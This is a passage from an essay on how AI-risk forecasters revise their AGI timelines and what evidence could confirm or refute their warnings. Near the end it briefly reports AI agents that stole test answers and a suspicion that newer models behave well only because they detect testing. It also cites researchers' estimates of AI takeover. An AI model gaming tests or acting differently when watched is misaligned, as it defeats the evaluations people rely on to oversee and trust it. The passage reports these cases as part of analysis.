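One of Kokotajlo's changes is harder to defend. He and Lifland forecast when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. They based this partly on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Until April 2026, Kokotajlo's median guess was that AI would first have to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years. He then cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He kept the milestone but made the evidence he required for it much easier to supply, and a reader could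 not have predicted that from his earlier writing.

In August, the group gave a better reason to rely less on this method: nobody knows what length of task corresponds to the milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. By then, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the milestone was November 2027, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after April 2030.

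The latest revision is the largest since 2025. METR's report on Anthropic implied that progress there was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance by then. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

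People who share their fears have criticized the size of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with its direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He thinks many people are making an update they should have made months earlier, since the companies had already said much of what METR reported. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured how far AI has automated AI research, which is little evidence of whether automated research would soon produce AI that is superhuman at everything. People who forecast later dates mostly doubt that it would.

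Other worried forecasters have published their errors too, in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that progress had been slower than the very fast scenario he had taken seriously. Ajeya Cotra had predicted in January 2026 that by the end of the year AI would manage, half the time, software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, up from about five, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. (METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours.)

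### The charge about diminishing returns

Some critics think that people who warn of AI risk should have revised their case for regulation when they pushed back their predicted dates. *Progressive "Groups", AI, and Diminishing Returns*, published in the newsletter From the New World in late 2024 as reports of a plateau were spreading, accuses "AI Doomers" of suddenly calling diminishing returns "obvious". It says the laws they wanted had depended on the claim that scaling would never reach diminishing returns. The writer also recalls conferences where people worried about AI answered evidence of a slowdown with hypotheticals, such as AI improving itself or becoming a new species.

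The newsletter doesn't name anyone who denied diminishing returns and later called them obvious, so its evidence has the same gap as Aaronson's essay about his colleagues. It also misdescribes scaling laws, which themselves predict diminishing returns. A person can accept diminishing returns and still want safety rules if they think models could become dangerous before the improvements run out.

Kokotajlo partly fits the description. In February 2025 he said "the pretraining slowdown" had helped shape his intuitions when he moved his median from 2027 to 2028. He still wanted regulation, but a one-year delay gave him little reason to stop supporting it.

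The charge is stronger against one feature of those laws. SB 1047, the California bill that the newsletter attacks, would have identified the models it covered partly by how much computing went into training them. That rule makes sense if danger depends mainly on the scale of training. If companies can get large gains in other ways, some dangerous models may fall below the threshold. People who accepted that bigger models were no longer the main source of progress therefore had a reason to reconsider the rule, though they could have rewritten it without abandoning its goal.

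The accusation returned after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes both men and introduces interviews with 20 people who work on AI safety. Most of them had moved their predicted dates for AGI slightly later, and they still generally wanted more regulation. Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner argued that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would be reason enough for many people to work on the problem.

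Russell can fairly give this answer, because his 2019 asteroid comparison assumed that the danger might be fifty years away. It is harder to defend for people who ask for emergency measures. Lifland and colleagues called in November 2026 for an urgent pause or slowdown *if* a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027. Moving the forecast back to 2035 would weaken the case for an immediate pause, even if it left the case for research and ordinary regulation intact. People who want a pause should say how late the forecast date would have to be for them to stop asking for one.

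The slowdown also turned out to be poor evidence that the worried side had lost the argument. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents had all kept working. When he predicted this in March 2025, people accused him of believing company hype, but his own forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low.

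### Can evidence count against the warning?

The two sides' records are not fully comparable. A skeptic's claim that AI will never do something can be refuted as soon as an AI does it, but nobody would survive to confirm a warning about a catastrophe that kills everyone. Anyone checking the record will therefore find that no such catastrophe has happened, whether the risk was high or low.

But survival is still evidence, and its strength depends on the forecast. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two recent estimates. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year, by killing or enslaving people or through disasters such as war. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

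Suppose a reader is evenly divided between Shlegeris's 20% and a skeptic's 0%. A normal year should lower the reader's confidence in Shlegeris's view only slightly, from 50% to 44% (0.8 ÷ 1.8). But if he repeated the forecast every year for ten years and nothing happened, the chance of such a quiet decade on his view would be 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, and the reader's confidence in his view should fall to about 10%. If the forecast were instead exactly 10% for the whole decade, a quiet decade would lower confidence in it only from 50% to 47%. People who make repeated, dated forecasts of disaster can therefore be shown to be unreliable, but this takes longer when the probabilities they give are lower.

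A warning is harder to test when it depends on an event that hasn't happened. In the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "it" means superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by giving away copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Another year without superintelligence isn't evidence against the book's main claim, which is about what happens after someone builds it. Critics are right that this claim can't be refuted safely. The same is true of a warning that a bridge will collapse under a heavy truck, so engineers test the theory behind the warning on smaller loads.

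Today's models provide early tests of the warning about more powerful AI. The agents that stole test answers supported the theory behind that warning, but critics can fairly ask whether well-behaved agents would have counted against it. A worried person may suspect that a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, a suspicion that the newer Claude models have already raised. But Carlsmith's rule doesn't allow someone to become more worried whatever a test shows. If bad behavior would raise their estimate of the risk, good behavior has to lower it, at least slightly. Someone who expects models to fake good behavior can lower their estimate only a little, but should then also be less alarmed when models openly misbehave.

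A separate argument is that extinction would be so much worse than an unnecessary delay that even a small chance of it can justify burdensome precautions. The newsletter's writer would answer that slowing research does great harm too. Either way, high stakes affect how much people should do about a given probability, but they don't raise that probability or excuse anyone from keeping a record of their predictions.

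### What would reassure them

Hubinger is one of the few who have publicly credited the good behavior of current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most large language models "pretty well aligned". He said the choice between what Claude 3 Opus and an ordinary person would each want after full reflection would be close, and that he would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about future systems. He likes a chart by his colleague Chris Olah of how hard the alignment problem might be. On that view, a worried person should think the easier levels more likely if simple methods keep working as models become more powerful.

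In *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". A real advance in understanding would therefore undercut the prediction, but the passage doesn't describe a result that would qualify. They also say they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. If no such AI exists by 2045, that could show they were wrong about the timing, but it would not show they were wrong about the danger.

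The 2023 forecasting study got a more precise answer. Its best crux was whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities by 2030, and finding none could reassure the worried participants. Its question about whether prominent safety researchers would become less worried bears only indirectly on alignment research. Such a change of opinion is easy to observe, but it leaves open what would convince those researchers.

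Technical work can reassure someone who is worried, as Yoshua Bengio's recent optimism shows, though in his case the work was his own.

The most urgent recent appeal has the vaguest condition. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Like LeCun's "beginning of a hint", "much better" is vague enough that two people could look at the same progress in 2027 and disagree about whether it had met the condition. A clearer commitment is possible, at least about dates. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the safety group Redwood Research, set out in advance how to judge Anthropic's forecast and predicted that events would clearly falsify it by the middle of 2027.
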